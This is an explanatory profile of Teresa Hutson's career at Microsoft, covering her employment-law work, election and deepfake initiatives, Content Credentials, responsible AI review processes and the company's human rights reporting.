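# Teresa Hutson's career at Microsoft

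## Legal training and employment law, to 2021

Teresa Hutson is a lawyer and, as of 2026, corporate vice president and general counsel for Microsoft's Technology and Services Group. According to the National Association of Women Lawyers, she leads legal support for the company's regulatory, compliance, engineering, sales and marketing work. She joined Microsoft from private practice in 2008, rose to lead its employment lawyers, and moved in 2021 to a group that dealt with democracy, accessibility and internet access.

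### The department and its ranks

Hutson has held her senior posts in Microsoft's Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs department (CELA), which is run by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. Smith is a lawyer who led the company's legal group for more than a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025), but CELA also handles work outside law. The World Economic Forum's *Brad Smith*, an undated profile from his time as chief legal officer, put the staff at more than 1,400 people in 55 countries, with duties that included patent licensing, corporate governance, philanthropy and government affairs. In September 2026, Smith also took charge of communications, which had been part of marketing (Bishop, *Internal memos*, 2026).

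The range of work in CELA made Hutson's later career possible. In a June 29, 2021 memo announcing a reorganization, Smith (2021) described teams for regulation, teams of lawyers who support Microsoft's products and sales, and "societal groups", which worked on matters such as sustainability and philanthropy. A lawyer in CELA could therefore move from running a legal team to running a program of public work without changing departments.

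Microsoft's lawyers have titles on two separate scales, the first of which shows legal seniority. Corporate counsel are near the bottom. Above them are assistant, associate and deputy general counsel, in the order usual in American companies, and then general counsel. The World Affairs Council's *Kristen Pugsley-Onsager* describes an assistant general counsel who manages lawyers across five time zones for the consumer sales organization. ChIPs' *Elke Suber* describes an associate general counsel who handles worldwide legal matters for the business that sells through partner companies. ChIPs' *Linda Norman* describes a deputy general counsel who leads the whole legal team for the gaming division and sits on CELA's senior leadership team. Even an assistant general counsel may therefore run a sizeable group, despite the title.

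Microsoft has had several general counsels at a time, though at most companies the title means the one lawyer in charge. In the 2021 memo, Smith promoted Lisa Tanzi to general counsel for the lawyers who support engineering and sales, and Hossein Nowbar to general counsel for corporate legal work. Bloomberg Government reported a similar division in 2025, with C.J. Mahoney as general counsel for products and services and Jonathan Palmer above the general counsels as chief legal officer.

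The second scale is the executive one, which also applies to non-lawyers and rises from vice president to corporate vice president to executive vice president. A deputy general counsel may or may not hold a rank on it. *Microsoft Corporation*, in the member list of the dispute-resolution institute CPR, lists Mahoney as "VP and Deputy General Counsel" but Cynthia Randall, who ran litigation, only as deputy general counsel. Hutson's titles vary in the same way between biographies.

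### Education and private practice

Hutson earned a Bachelor of Arts in English and Textual Studies from Syracuse University and then a law degree (J.D.) from Cornell Law School. Concordia's *Teresa Hutson* (2024) and NAWL both list these degrees but give no years.

She then practiced in the San Francisco office of Paul Hastings LLP, a large commercial law firm. The fullest account of that work is a 2018 speaker biography published by ChIPs, a network for women in technology, law and policy. It describes two kinds of cases, one of which was wage and hour class actions. In these, one or a few workers sue on behalf of a large group, claiming that the employer broke the same pay rule for all of them, for instance by not paying overtime. Small underpayments can add up to large sums across a group. Ten unpaid minutes a shift comes to about 40 hours a year for a full-time worker, or about 400,000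 hours for a class of 10,000.

The other cases were suits by individuals over discrimination, sexual harassment, wrongful termination, retaliation and disability accommodation. Such suits concern how an employer treated one person, such as whether a manager punished someone for complaining or whether the company made reasonable adjustments for an employee with a disability. Hutson also advised companies on how to comply with the rules before anyone sued.

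Her clients included UPS, Target, Wal-Mart, Safeway, UBS, Bechtel, Amgen and Microsoft. All are large employers, so she evidently represented the employer's side in these disputes. Several have many hourly workers, which makes wage and hour claims expensive. ChIPs did not specify which cases she handled for which clients, so her work for Microsoft as an outside lawyer is unknown. The year she joined the firm is also unknown.

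### From the migration team to HR Legal

Microsoft hired Hutson in 2008. Her first documented post there was assistant general counsel in charge of the Global Employment and Migration team. At Microsoft, "migration" means moving employees across borders, including handling their visas and work permits. This legal work is routine and heavy for a company that recruits engineers worldwide, because new hires can't start without the permits they need.

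The management structure above Hutson changed in January 2011, when Microsoft created the post of vice president and deputy general counsel for HR law in its legal department, then called Legal & Corporate Affairs. The post brought three fields under one lawyer. Smith (2011), in *Human Resources Law Expert Joins Microsoft Legal Team*, listed them as employment and benefits law, global migration, and employee relations investigations, and explained that the law in these fields had been changing faster. The first holder was Karen Jones, who came from the Seattle firm Riddell Williams with 30 years in employment law and had worked closely with Microsoft as an outside lawyer.

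Dev Stahlkopf later held the post. According to her biography on BigMarker, an online events platform, she led the employment law teams as associate general counsel, then HR Legal as vice president and deputy general counsel, before becoming Microsoft's general counsel. Hutson had taken over HR Legal by 2018. It is not certain that she directly followed Stahlkopf, but their biographies describe the group's four teams in almost the same words, which suggests there was little time or reorganization between their tenures. All three women had come from private practice in employment law, and both Jones and Hutson had Microsoft as a client before joining it. Microsoft seems to have filled this job with lawyers whose work it already knew.

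It is less clear when she became a vice president. In 2018 ChIPs listed her only as deputy general counsel. *Teresa Hutson bio* (2023), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists her as "Vice President and Deputy General Counsel", as does every later biography. She may have become a vice president some time after taking over the group, or she may have been one from the start, as Jones and Stahlkopf were, and the 2018 text left it out.

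The HR Legal Group advised Microsoft as an employer. According to ChIPs, Hutson oversaw four teams in 2018, which handled immigration, employment law, employment compliance and equal employment opportunity (EEO) investigations. American EEO law forbids discrimination at work on grounds such as sex, race, age or disability. The lawyers in the first three teams advised the company, while the investigators had to find out whether an employee's complaint was true.

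### Investigating complaints

A lawsuit brought Microsoft's investigations under public attack in Hutson's first documented year as head of the group. Katherine Moussouris, a former cybersecurity engineer at the company, had sued in September 2015, and two other women joined her later. They alleged that Microsoft paid and promoted women in technical jobs less than men, and they asked to represent some 8,600 women. Microsoft denied the allegations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corporation* dates the end of the case to November 2020, so the case ran through most of Hutson's documented time at HR Legal. Her biographies do not mention it, and her part in the defense is not known.

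Documents from the suit made Microsoft's internal investigations an issue. Female engineers in the United States complained of gender-related mistreatment 238 times between 2010 and 2016, according to *‘I felt so alone’*, an April 2018 article in The Spokesman-Review. Of these complaints, 118 concerned gender discrimination, and Microsoft's investigators found a breach of company policy in one.

Kathleen Hogan, the head of human resources, had answered the criticism in an email to all employees on March 15, 2018. According to *Making sure every voice is heard* (Hogan, 2018), after an employee raised a concern, either human resources or the Employee Relations Investigations Team, part of CELA, contacted the employee, proposed next steps and gave an expected timeline. An investigation followed, with updates along the way and a message at the end. Employees could discuss their complaints throughout.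 Hogan conceded that people found the process formal and lacking in empathy.

She also published figures for the previous fiscal year, in a U.S. workforce of more than 65,000:

| Type of complaint | Number | Supported in whole or part |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 83 | nearly 50% |
| Gender discrimination | 84 | around 10% |

The company dismissed someone in more than half of the supported harassment complaints. Hogan called the year broadly representative of earlier ones and said that reports of investigators rarely siding with the complainant were based on a misreading of partial data.

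The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile. If investigators had upheld a tenth of the engineers' 118 discrimination complaints, there would have been about 12 findings rather than one. The gap may be partly due to what each side counted. The plaintiffs looked at female engineers over seven years, while Hogan looked at all U.S. staff over one year and included complaints upheld only in part. Engineers' complaints may also have been upheld less often than other employees', and Hogan's email does not rule that out. The figures are in any case a weak basis for judging Hutson, because they cover years up to mid-2017 and the earliest evidence that she led the group is from 2018.

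The group's structure created a more lasting difficulty. The same deputy general counsel oversaw the lawyers who advised Microsoft on employment claims and the investigators who decided whether an employee's claim had substance, so an employee with a grievance might reasonably doubt that the office was neutral. The Spokesman-Review quoted a former employee who said human resources was there "to protect the company's interests". However, investigators in the legal department are further removed from the manager under complaint than the manager's own HR staff are, and they are more likely to know what the law requires.

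In April 2019, after a new wave of complaints from employees, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella announced that all workplace investigations worldwide would move under CELA, the company's legal department. GeekWire's *Internal memo Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella promises HR overhaul* reported that Microsoft would also add staff to look into complaints and create an Employee Advocacy Team in human resources to guide employees through the process.

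It is uncertain whether Hutson ran the enlarged operation. The 2018 biography listed investigations among her responsibilities. Later biographies, including those from ITU, Concordia and NAWL, list only immigration, employment law and compliance. They are shorter and may have left investigations out, or the investigators may have left her group when Nadella centralized the work. By 2022 Microsoft had a Workplace Investigations Team with its own leader.

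Figures for the following years come from ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that Microsoft's board hired after shareholders voted in 2021 for an outside review. GeekWire reported that the firm counted 721 complaints of sexual harassment and gender discrimination from 2019 through 2021. Microsoft's investigators had found policy violations in 19% of them and lesser "founded concerns" in another 4.5%, and had judged 62% unsubstantiated. The count combines harassment and discrimination, so it does not show whether discrimination complaints still succeeded as rarely as in Hogan's year.

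In December 2017 Microsoft stopped requiring private arbitration of sexual harassment claims, so the limited number of employees whose contracts had such a clause could go to court. It drew up disciplinary guidelines in 2020 to make punishments more consistent, and in 2021 it added investigation outcomes for conduct that fell short of the company's values without breaking its anti-harassment policy. Hogan presented the arbitration decision as the leadership's, and Microsoft's *Building a more inclusive workplace* credits the later two measures to the company. Neither text names Hutson, so there is no good reason to attribute any of these changes to her, although an employment law group would ordinarily be involved in such measures.

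### Pro bono work and the move in 2021

Outside her job, Hutson has done pro bono legal work on immigration and veterans' rights. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's 2023 speaker page, *Teresa Hutson*, and Concordia's 2024 biography both mention it. She knew the field of immigration from Microsoft, although securing permits for a company's engineers differs from helping an individual migrant. Neither biography names a client, case or organization, and both use the present tense, so it is unclear when the work began.

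Hutson left HR Legal in the reorganization of mid-2021. The lawyers who supported human resources moved into Nowbar's new corporate legal team, along with those for litigation, competition and intellectual property. Hutson went to lead Technology and Corporate Responsibility, one of the societal groups. In the memo announcing the move, Smith wrote that she had "done a terrific job in recent years leading our HR Legal group", and called her new post a "business leadership role". Such praise is standard in announcements, and Smith gave no details, but it is the only published assessment of her employment law years by someone who had supervised them.

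## Leading Microsoft's work on democracy, access and rights, 2021 to early 2025

Hutson took over Technology and Corporate Responsibility (TCR) in mid-2021, as the group was losing two of its main areas of work and gaining several others. Her predecessor, Shelley McKinley, had led it for four years and left to become chief legal officer of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform. Under McKinley, according to a biography in *G7 A Call to Action*, TCR worked on responsible AI, accessibility, environmental sustainability, criminal justice reform and internet access. It also ran university partnerships and the company's social responsibility reporting.

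In his memo of June 29, 2021, Smith redrew the group's boundaries:

| Change | Work |
|---|---|
| Stayed | Broadband, accessibility, university and academic relations |
| Grew | Justice reform, racial equity |
| Came in | The Defending Democracy program, work against disinformation, support for independent journalism |
| Left | Responsible AI (to Julie Brill), environmental sustainability (to Lucas Joppa, who now reported to Smith) |

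Sustainability therefore left TCR as Hutson arrived, so any account that places it under her is wrong. The mistake is easy to make because the group kept its name and McKinley's biography includes sustainability.

Brill, the chief privacy officer, also became responsible for digital safety and accessibility compliance. Smith expected governments to pass many new technology laws, and he wanted most of the regulatory work in two teams, Brill's and a cybersecurity team under Tom Burt. Hutson kept the wider work on accessibility, but most of what remained in her group was voluntary. Few laws required Microsoft to connect a certain number of people to the internet or help a certain number of newsrooms, so the company set its own targets and usually counted the results itself. Hutson first took charge of responsible AI and digital safety in 2025.

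### A promotion and a new name

Hutson was a corporate vice president by December 2022. *Microsoft plans to increase digital connectivity and skills building in Africa*, published in Security Africa Magazine on December 16, 2022, gives her that title at TCR. GeekWire's 2025 summary of her career lists her first as vice president of TCR and then as corporate vice president of the renamed group. She was probably promoted in the 18 months between the memo and the Security Africa article, but GeekWire may have shortened her title, in which case she could have held the higher rank from the start.

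Microsoft's bylines don't reliably show which title Hutson held when a post was published, because the company changes them on old posts. One Microsoft listing shows her December 2022 post under the title "Technology for Fundamental Rights", a name the group had not yet adopted. Another Microsoft page gives the older TCR title even for an October 2024 post.

The group probably changed its name from TCR to Technology for Fundamental Rights (TFR) between June and November 2023. Hutson appeared at the 2023 Copenhagen Democracy Summit as head of TCR, and she still had that title in Devex's *Microsoft’s approach to the current media crisis* (2023), an interview of June 8. Smith and Hutson's *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (2023), dated November 7, has the new name in her byline, though Microsoft may have altered that byline later too.

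The work seems to have changed less than the name. The Copenhagen biography lists democratic institutions, reliable information, racial justice, human rights in Microsoft's supply chain, internet access and accessible technology. The later biography, which Concordia published in September 2024, has nearly the same list, but with "fair and inclusive societies" in place of racial justice.

### Internet access and skills

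Between December 2022 and October 2024, Hutson signed six posts on Microsoft's policy blog, five alone and one with Smith. Communications staff usually help write such posts, so they are better evidence of what the company promised than of what she thought.

The largest promise concerned Airband, a Microsoft program that gives internet providers seed money, technical advice and a business model. In *Expanding our commitments in Africa* (December 14, 2022), Microsoft committed to bringing internet access to 100 million Africans by the end of 2025, and to 250 million people worldwide. By its own count, it had by then reached 51 million people, 9 million of them in Africa, so it had three years to reach another 91 million Africans. A new partnership with the satellite company Viasat was to connect about 5 million of those. Local providers would connect most of the others, and in some places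 they also had to supply electricity, since nearly 600 million Africans had none.

Microsoft paired this with free cybersecurity courses on LinkedIn, which it owns. It also offered a year of the site's paid service to the first 10,000 African learners who earned a certificate in systems administration.

Hutson returned to the subject on October 16, 2024, in Microsoft's *Bridging the digital divide* (2024). She acknowledged that Microsoft had started Airband in 2017 hoping that TV white spaces, the unused frequencies between television channels, would be a cheap way to reach rural Americans, but had concluded that it could not rely on one technology. Its partners also turned to fiber, fixed wireless and satellite.

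By then the partners had extended coverage to 7.4 million people in rural America and nearly 100 million abroad, or about 107 million in all. The target was still 250 million. To meet it, Microsoft had to add more people in a little over 14 months than it had in the previous seven years.

In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had provided internet access to more than 117 million people in Africa, passing its target for the continent early. By then, Hutson's group had merged into a larger one.

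These totals are hard to interpret. "Coverage" normally means that a network reaches someone's home, but people with coverage may be unable to afford a connection or a device. The totals also make it hard to separate Microsoft's contribution from other funding. In the United States, Microsoft's partners had received more than $725 million in government awards, and Hutson acknowledges in her post that none of the American progress would have been possible without Congress.

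### Newsrooms

On March 27, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced the Media Viability Accelerator, a web platform to help independent news outlets survive as businesses. Its partners were USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media. Outlets would pool performance data and see what worked for others. A marketplace would connect them with investors, advertisers and suppliers. Microsoft contributed data analysis and cloud services, and expected 500 news organizations to have access once the platform opened.

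More than 260 outlets signed up during the pilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *Microsoft Democracy Forward program manager on saving local news, media viability*. Ginny Badanes ran Democracy Forward, the Microsoft initiative responsible for this work, and set a new goal of about 2,000. Sign-ups are weak evidence that the project achieved its purpose of keeping newspapers open.

In the Devex interview, Hutson explained the company's interest in this work. Microsoft sponsored the interview and Devex edited it for length, but the answers are in her voice. "Business does better in a democracy," she said, adding that about 95% of Microsoft's business was in democratic countries. She described journalism as a source of the facts people need to hold power to account. Her argument is openly commercial, and it gives a plainer reason for a software company to pay for newsroom tools than the blog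 posts do.

### Promises for the 2024 elections

More than two billion people would be able to vote in national elections in the 14 months after November 2023. Generative AI had made it cheap to produce deepfakes, realistic but false recordings or images of real people. Smith and Hutson responded with five commitments. Microsoft would give campaigns a tool for signing their images and videos, and a team to advise them on AI and cybersecurity. It would open a channel for election authorities to reach its security staff. It endorsed a US Senate bill against deceptive AI content in political advertisements about federal candidates, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. Its search engine, Bing, would direct voters to authoritative sources.

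Hutson's name was on the announcement, but other parts of Microsoft did some of the work. Engineers in Azure, the cloud business, built the signing tool, and the advisory team belonged to Microsoft Philanthropies, which Kate Behncken led.

In February 2024, technology companies made a joint pledge at the Munich Security Conference. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. They agreed to eight commitments, including detecting and responding to deceptive election content and educating the public.

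Two of Hutson's posts that spring followed from the pledge. *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections*, published on April 22, announced that Microsoft was extending its signing tools from American campaigns to political parties in the European Union and news organizations worldwide, free through 2024. The package consisted of a web application for signing files, a phone app that signed pictures and recordings as the user made them, and a public website where anyone could check a file.

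On May 7, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI (Microsoft, 2024). The money went to an AARP program for older adults, the election organization International IDEA, the nonprofit Partnership on AI, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard behind the signing tools. The fund amounted to a tenth of a cent for each of two billion voters, so it could matter only if the grantees trained people who would train others.

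### How Content Credentials work, and where they fail

Content Credentials are signed records that travel with a file and state where it came from. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A campaign photographer takes a picture, and the software computes a hash from it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The software writes a record that contains the hash and details such as who made the picture, when, and whether AI generated it.
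3. The campaign signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A certificate ties the key to the campaign's name, so an impostor without the key can't produce the same signature.
4. The software attaches the signed record to the picture as metadata, meaning information stored alongside the image.
5. A viewer clicks a small pin on the picture. The viewer's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record and checks the signature. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the picture since the campaign signed it.

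An editor with compatible software can crop the picture and add a new signed entry to its recorded history.

The credentials' weakest point is that they are attached to files as metadata, which is easy to lose, although Smith and Hutson described them as "creating a permanent record". A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, and many websites discard metadata when a user uploads a file. Redmondmag's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI Generated Media* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers listed metadata stripping among the method's limits.

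A missing credential also doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake, since most genuine pictures have never had one and people who make deepfakes have no reason to sign them honestly. The system does help a campaign prove that a picture is its own, but a valid signature doesn't make the picture truthful. A campaign can sign a staged scene or a misleading crop, and the history records only changes made after the first signature.

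*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a study by a team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compared signed metadata with invisible watermarks and fingerprints. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the image itself, so it may survive a screenshot. A fingerprint is a compact description of an image, kept in a database, that lets software recognize later copies. The team found that each method has limitations when used alone. The Decoder covered the study under a harsher headline, *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, and added that new laws assume that it does.

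Hutson's April 2024 post was more careful than the announcement five months earlier. She acknowledged that credentials were "not a panacea" for deepfakes and presented them as one part of a defense.

### What became of the election pledges

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the Munich accord a year after the companies signed it. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compares the eight commitments with what each company reported in reply to Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website, and in reply to the center itself. Fewer than half of the companies reported in either of the last two ways. On average, a report addressed about two-thirds of the commitments.

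Microsoft did better than most companies. It was one of six that responded all three times, and the center named it among those that reported progress on several commitments. But the center judged that every company had only partly met a substantial share of its commitments.

The ratings measure how well a company reported, not how well it performed. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the staff assumed the companies' statements were truthful and checked none of them against outside evidence. The accord did not provide for an audit.

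Matthew Masterson, director of information integrity at Democracy Forward, sent Microsoft's submission on January 22, 2025, and the Brennan Center (2025) published it. Masterson reported hundreds of training sessions on deepfakes in more than 20 countries, with over 3,000 participants. Arizona's secretary of state had become the first chief election official to use Content Credentials, and LinkedIn had become the first major platform to display them. This implies that voters on the other large platforms could not yet see the Content Credentials pin during most of the 2024 campaigns.

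Ads from an American campaign about deepfakes appeared on screens more than 30 million times and led to over 20,000 visits to official election websites, about one visit for every 1,500 appearances. Some people may have learned from the ads without clicking, but the number of appearances is weak evidence of what voters took in.

The work funded by the grants also ran late for the elections that had prompted it. International IDEA had trained election bodies from 26 countries and planned to train about 40 more in the first half of 2025. The fund paid for new C2PA learning materials, which were due in February 2025, three months after the US election. The AARP program moved faster. It trained 93 partner organizations to pass the material on and sent a guide to a community of 500,000 older adults.

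### Hutson in her own words

The best record of Hutson speaking without a script is the Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024), the transcript of a July 19, 2024 panel where she appeared with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI. Hutson thought that election interference by foreign states had not been very effective so far, because the public countered false stories almost at once. She worried more about deceptive content that reaches people one to one. Content Credentials help least with such content, since a voter who gets a fake phone call has no pin to click.

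The moderator asked how the truth could outrun a lie. Hutson replied that technology was only part of the answer, since both could spread through the same channels, and wondered whether people ignored the truth because they did not trust the speaker. She said governments, the media, universities and technology companies all had to rebuild trust. "These are human problems," she said. "They're not technology problems." Her answer went deeper than the posts she signed, because a digital signature can show that a statement came from a government but doesn't give people who distrust that government a reason to believe it.

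Her position on regulation was close to Microsoft's commercial interest. She said the company had called for rules on AI, and named fake pornography of teenage girls as something everyone could agree to regulate. But she did not want the states to write the rules, because "50 states regulating this will make business impossible". Rice was more skeptical and warned that regulators would regulate even what they did not understand. When an audience member asked how government could encourage innovation, Hutson first suggested making it easier for talented people to immigrate, a subject she knew from her years in employment law.

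At the seventh Paris Peace Forum, in November 2024, Hutson said that deepfakes had not significantly changed that year's election results, according to GZERO Media's *Rebuilding post-election trust in the age of AI*, an account of a discussion presented in partnership with Microsoft. The Brennan Center also knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had decided a major election, but it warned against taking much comfort from that.

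Hutson thought the damage from deepfakes was that people lost confidence in what they saw online, which she called the "liar's dividend". The term usually means something narrower, that a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake because the public knows convincing fakes exist. Content Credentials are better suited to this problem than to catching deepfakes, because a newsroom that signed its recording at the time can show where it came from. Hutson also feared that fake sexual images of women in public life would keep other women from seeking office or leadership, a harm that remains even when everyone knows the images are fake.

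## Responsible AI, human rights and the return to legal work, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Microsoft put Hutson in charge of the new Trusted Technology Group. Her programs since 2021 had been mostly voluntary, but the new group also had to make sure the company followed privacy, online safety and AI laws. GeekWire reported that the group combined Hutson's Technology for Fundamental Rights unit with the Privacy, Safety and Regulatory Affairs Group and the Office of Responsible AI.

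Hutson explained the reason for the new group in a LinkedIn post. Microsoft had sorted its public commitments into four "pillars": expanding opportunity, earning trust, protecting fundamental rights and advancing sustainability. It was now merging trust and fundamental rights, and the new group reflected that change. She wrote that AI could change the world, but that Microsoft had to build it "so that it is both useful and trusted". She did not explain why the two pillars belonged together, but one practical reason may be that their subjects overlap. A face recognition product, for example, raises questions about privacy, discrimination and freedom of assembly.

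The merger put digital safety under Hutson, along with responsible AI, which Smith had moved elsewhere when she arrived in 2021. Microsoft's *Building trusted and trustworthy technology*, an undated page, also lists accessibility, privacy, human rights, supply chain integrity and a program called Tech for Society. Tech for Society covers democracy, reliable information and media literacy, so her earlier work on elections and news had a place in the new structure.

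She shared authority over AI with many others. Natasha Crampton was chief responsible AI officer. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, led a Responsible AI Council that met quarterly, and a committee of the board received regular reports. Each product division also had a corporate vice president who was accountable for the division's compliance with the rules. Hutson's group included the office that wrote those rules and oversaw the reviews, but the divisions built the products.

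### The 2025 report on responsible AI

Hutson and Crampton signed the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the second in an annual series. They also announced it on the company's blog on June 20, 2025, according to the listing of Microsoft's *On the Issues*. The report mostly covers 2024, before the Trusted Technology Group existed, so its figures describe the system Hutson took over and provide little information about how she ran it.

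In the blog post *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Hutson and Crampton (2025) made a largely commercial case for responsible AI, as Hutson had for supporting journalism. They wrote that trustworthy AI "is good for business" and cited a survey by the research firm IDC in which over 30% of respondents called the lack of governance and risk management tools the main barrier to adopting AI. More than 75% of those who used responsible AI tools to manage risk said the tools had helped with matters such as privacy, customer experience and reputation. The survey is weak evidence that the tools work, because it carries Microsoft's name and Microsoft offers such tools to its customers.

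### How Microsoft reviews a product before release

The reviews apply the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI systems. The company first wrote the Standard in 2019, published a revised version in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. The procedure follows a framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and works roughly like this:

1. The product team identifies what could go wrong. A red team, whose members attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, may help.
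2. The team measures how often the problems occur by running large sets of test conversations and grading the answers.
3. It adds safeguards, such as further training, standing instructions to the model, or filters on what goes in and comes out. Then it tests again.
4. It documents this work. In 2024 Microsoft introduced an internal tool that collects the Standard's requirements in one place.
5. Experts from outside the product team review how the team has handled the risks. They can recommend changes or require them before release.
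6. After release, the team collects complaints from users and deals with new problems.

Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, or about 25 a week. Microsoft handled the volume partly by having a wider network of employees prepare teams for review. The cases included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of its own small Phi models. The total measures the reviewers' workload but not their strictness, because it counts requests for guidance rather than products that the reviewers delayed or stopped.

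In the Phi models, the testing found risks that Microsoft then reduced. After several rounds of attacks and retraining, the Phi 3 team measured an average fall of 75% in harmful output. Phi 4 could process speech, which created a new risk because a voice may reveal things the speaker has not chosen to disclose. In tests, the model inferred sensitive attributes such as personality or country of origin in 27% of cases. The rate fell to 0.4% when the team added a standing instruction not to do so. But the lower rate applies only if developers keep that instruction, which they can remove because Microsoft released Phi openly.

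The EU's AI Act has banned some AI practices outright since February 2, 2025, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or character. Microsoft sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find existing systems that might fall under the bans, and experts followed up on the answers. Microsoft kept the questions in its internal tool for new projects. It also changed its contracts to prohibit customers from using its AI services for the banned practices.

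### How a high-risk use is escalated

A separate program, Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies, handles the riskiest cases. Employees must report an AI system to it if the system's foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| It could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities | Software that decides who gets health care first |
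| It could cause significant physical or psychological injury | Safety alarms in a factory |
| It could restrict human rights | Cameras with image recognition in public places |

The criteria include misuse, so a team can't avoid review by saying it intends the product for a harmless use. They also cover all kinds of AI, although generative AI accounted for 77% of the cases in 2024. The program's staff include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and a panel of specialists from elsewhere in Microsoft advises on difficult cases. The review ends in requirements specific to the product, which often go beyond the Standard.

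One risk of Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's assistant, was that it would imitate a real person's voice. The product team added a check that blocks the assistant's speech if it differs too much from the voices users can choose from. This is simpler than trying to recognize every voice someone might want to imitate.

Health care and the life sciences produced more cases than any other field. One was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that a draft would include something the radiologist had not found or omit a finding's location in the body. Under the requirements, the feature is off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and the radiologist must approve the draft before it can enter a patient's record.

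More than 100 radiologists tried Smart Impression on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft presents these rates as a success, but they don't measure accuracy, because a tired radiologist may approve a wrong draft. Microsoft names overreliance as a common concern in health cases.

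Crampton signed the next foreword alone, in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The report announced a redesigned Standard covering models, platforms and applications. It also reported more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 through June 2026.

### Human rights

Hutson alone signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report* (2025), which replaced two earlier publications, one on human rights and one on the supply chain. Laws in Britain, Australia, Canada and Norway require large companies to report on matters such as forced labor in their supply chains. On December 2, 2025, Microsoft's board approved the report to meet these requirements, and Penny Pritzker signed for the board.

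Microsoft had carried out two human rights impact assessments in the preceding fiscal year. Such assessments examine how a company's activities could harm people, whether or not the harm would affect the company. The first covered everything from suppliers to the use of Microsoft's products, and the second covered the development and deployment of generative AI.

An outside expert did the first assessment, which Microsoft commissioned in 2024. The assessors judged how severe each possible harm would be and how closely Microsoft was connected to it. They then reviewed what the company was already doing, and consulted outsiders, including people whose rights were at stake. The result was five priority areas:

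- accessibility
- digital safety and privacy
- responsible AI
- labor rights and employee wellbeing
- responsible sourcing

Four of these correspond to subjects Microsoft lists under trusted technology. The exception, labor rights and employee wellbeing, is close to the field where Hutson began her career. Microsoft linked the topic's inclusion to growing risks to wellbeing at work.

In the foreword, Hutson wrote that the assessments had confirmed Microsoft's policies addressed its most serious risks. This claim is about what the policies cover, which does not show that they prevent harm. She also wrote that the findings had helped Microsoft see where to strengthen governance, training and contact with outside groups.

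### The Israeli Ministry of Defense

The hardest case in the human rights report, which covers it in two paragraphs, is the possible misuse of Microsoft's technology in the war between Israel and Hamas. By the summer of 2025, Microsoft already had an outside investigation under way, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The Guardian then published detailed allegations that a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense was conducting mass surveillance of civilians. In response, Microsoft redirected the investigation and brought in an independent consulting firm for technical help.

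In September 2025, while the investigation continued, Microsoft disabled a set of services for a unit of the ministry. The company said it had acted on evidence from the investigation to ensure compliance with its terms of service. The two paragraphs do not name the unit or the services, or specify which of the newspaper's allegations the evidence supported.

The account invites several objections. Microsoft cut off some services to one unit, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks it should stop supplying the ministry altogether. It based the decision on its contract terms, not on a finding that anyone's rights had been violated. And a newspaper's reporting, not the company's own checks, redirected the investigation.

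The last objection reflects a problem for any cloud company. Customers store data with the company on the understanding that it will not look through their files, so it may be unable to see what they are doing. Sensitive Uses review is of limited help because it covers AI systems that Microsoft develops or deploys, while a customer can build a surveillance system from ordinary storage and computing. A cloud company has a better chance of preventing misuse before it signs a contract, when it can still ask what the customer wants the services for.

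Microsoft responded that it had given employees more ways to report concerns about how customers use its technology, and that it was strengthening its pre-contract review for deals that need extra human rights checks. It promised to describe its progress in the next human rights report. Hutson did not mention Israel in her foreword. She wrote more generally that geopolitical instability required close coordination across the company and a "conflict-sensitive, human-rights lens".

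There is no evidence that Hutson decided to disable the services. Microsoft gives responsibility for its human rights program to CELA, the department under Smith, and has not attributed the decision to any individual. Within CELA, the Responsible Business Practices team coordinates the checks. That team was probably in Hutson's group, since GeekWire later listed responsible business practices among the group's subjects. If so, she oversaw some of the procedures that the case tested.

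### General counsel

Hutson ran the Trusted Technology Group for less than a year. Her time there probably ended because of a change that began when C.J. Mahoney left another part of the legal department. On January 6, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Taps Microsoft’s Mahoney as Its Next Top Lawyer* (2026) reported that Mahoney, the general counsel for Microsoft's products and services, was leaving to become Meta's chief legal officer. Mahoney had been a trade official in the first Trump administration and joined Microsoft in 2021.

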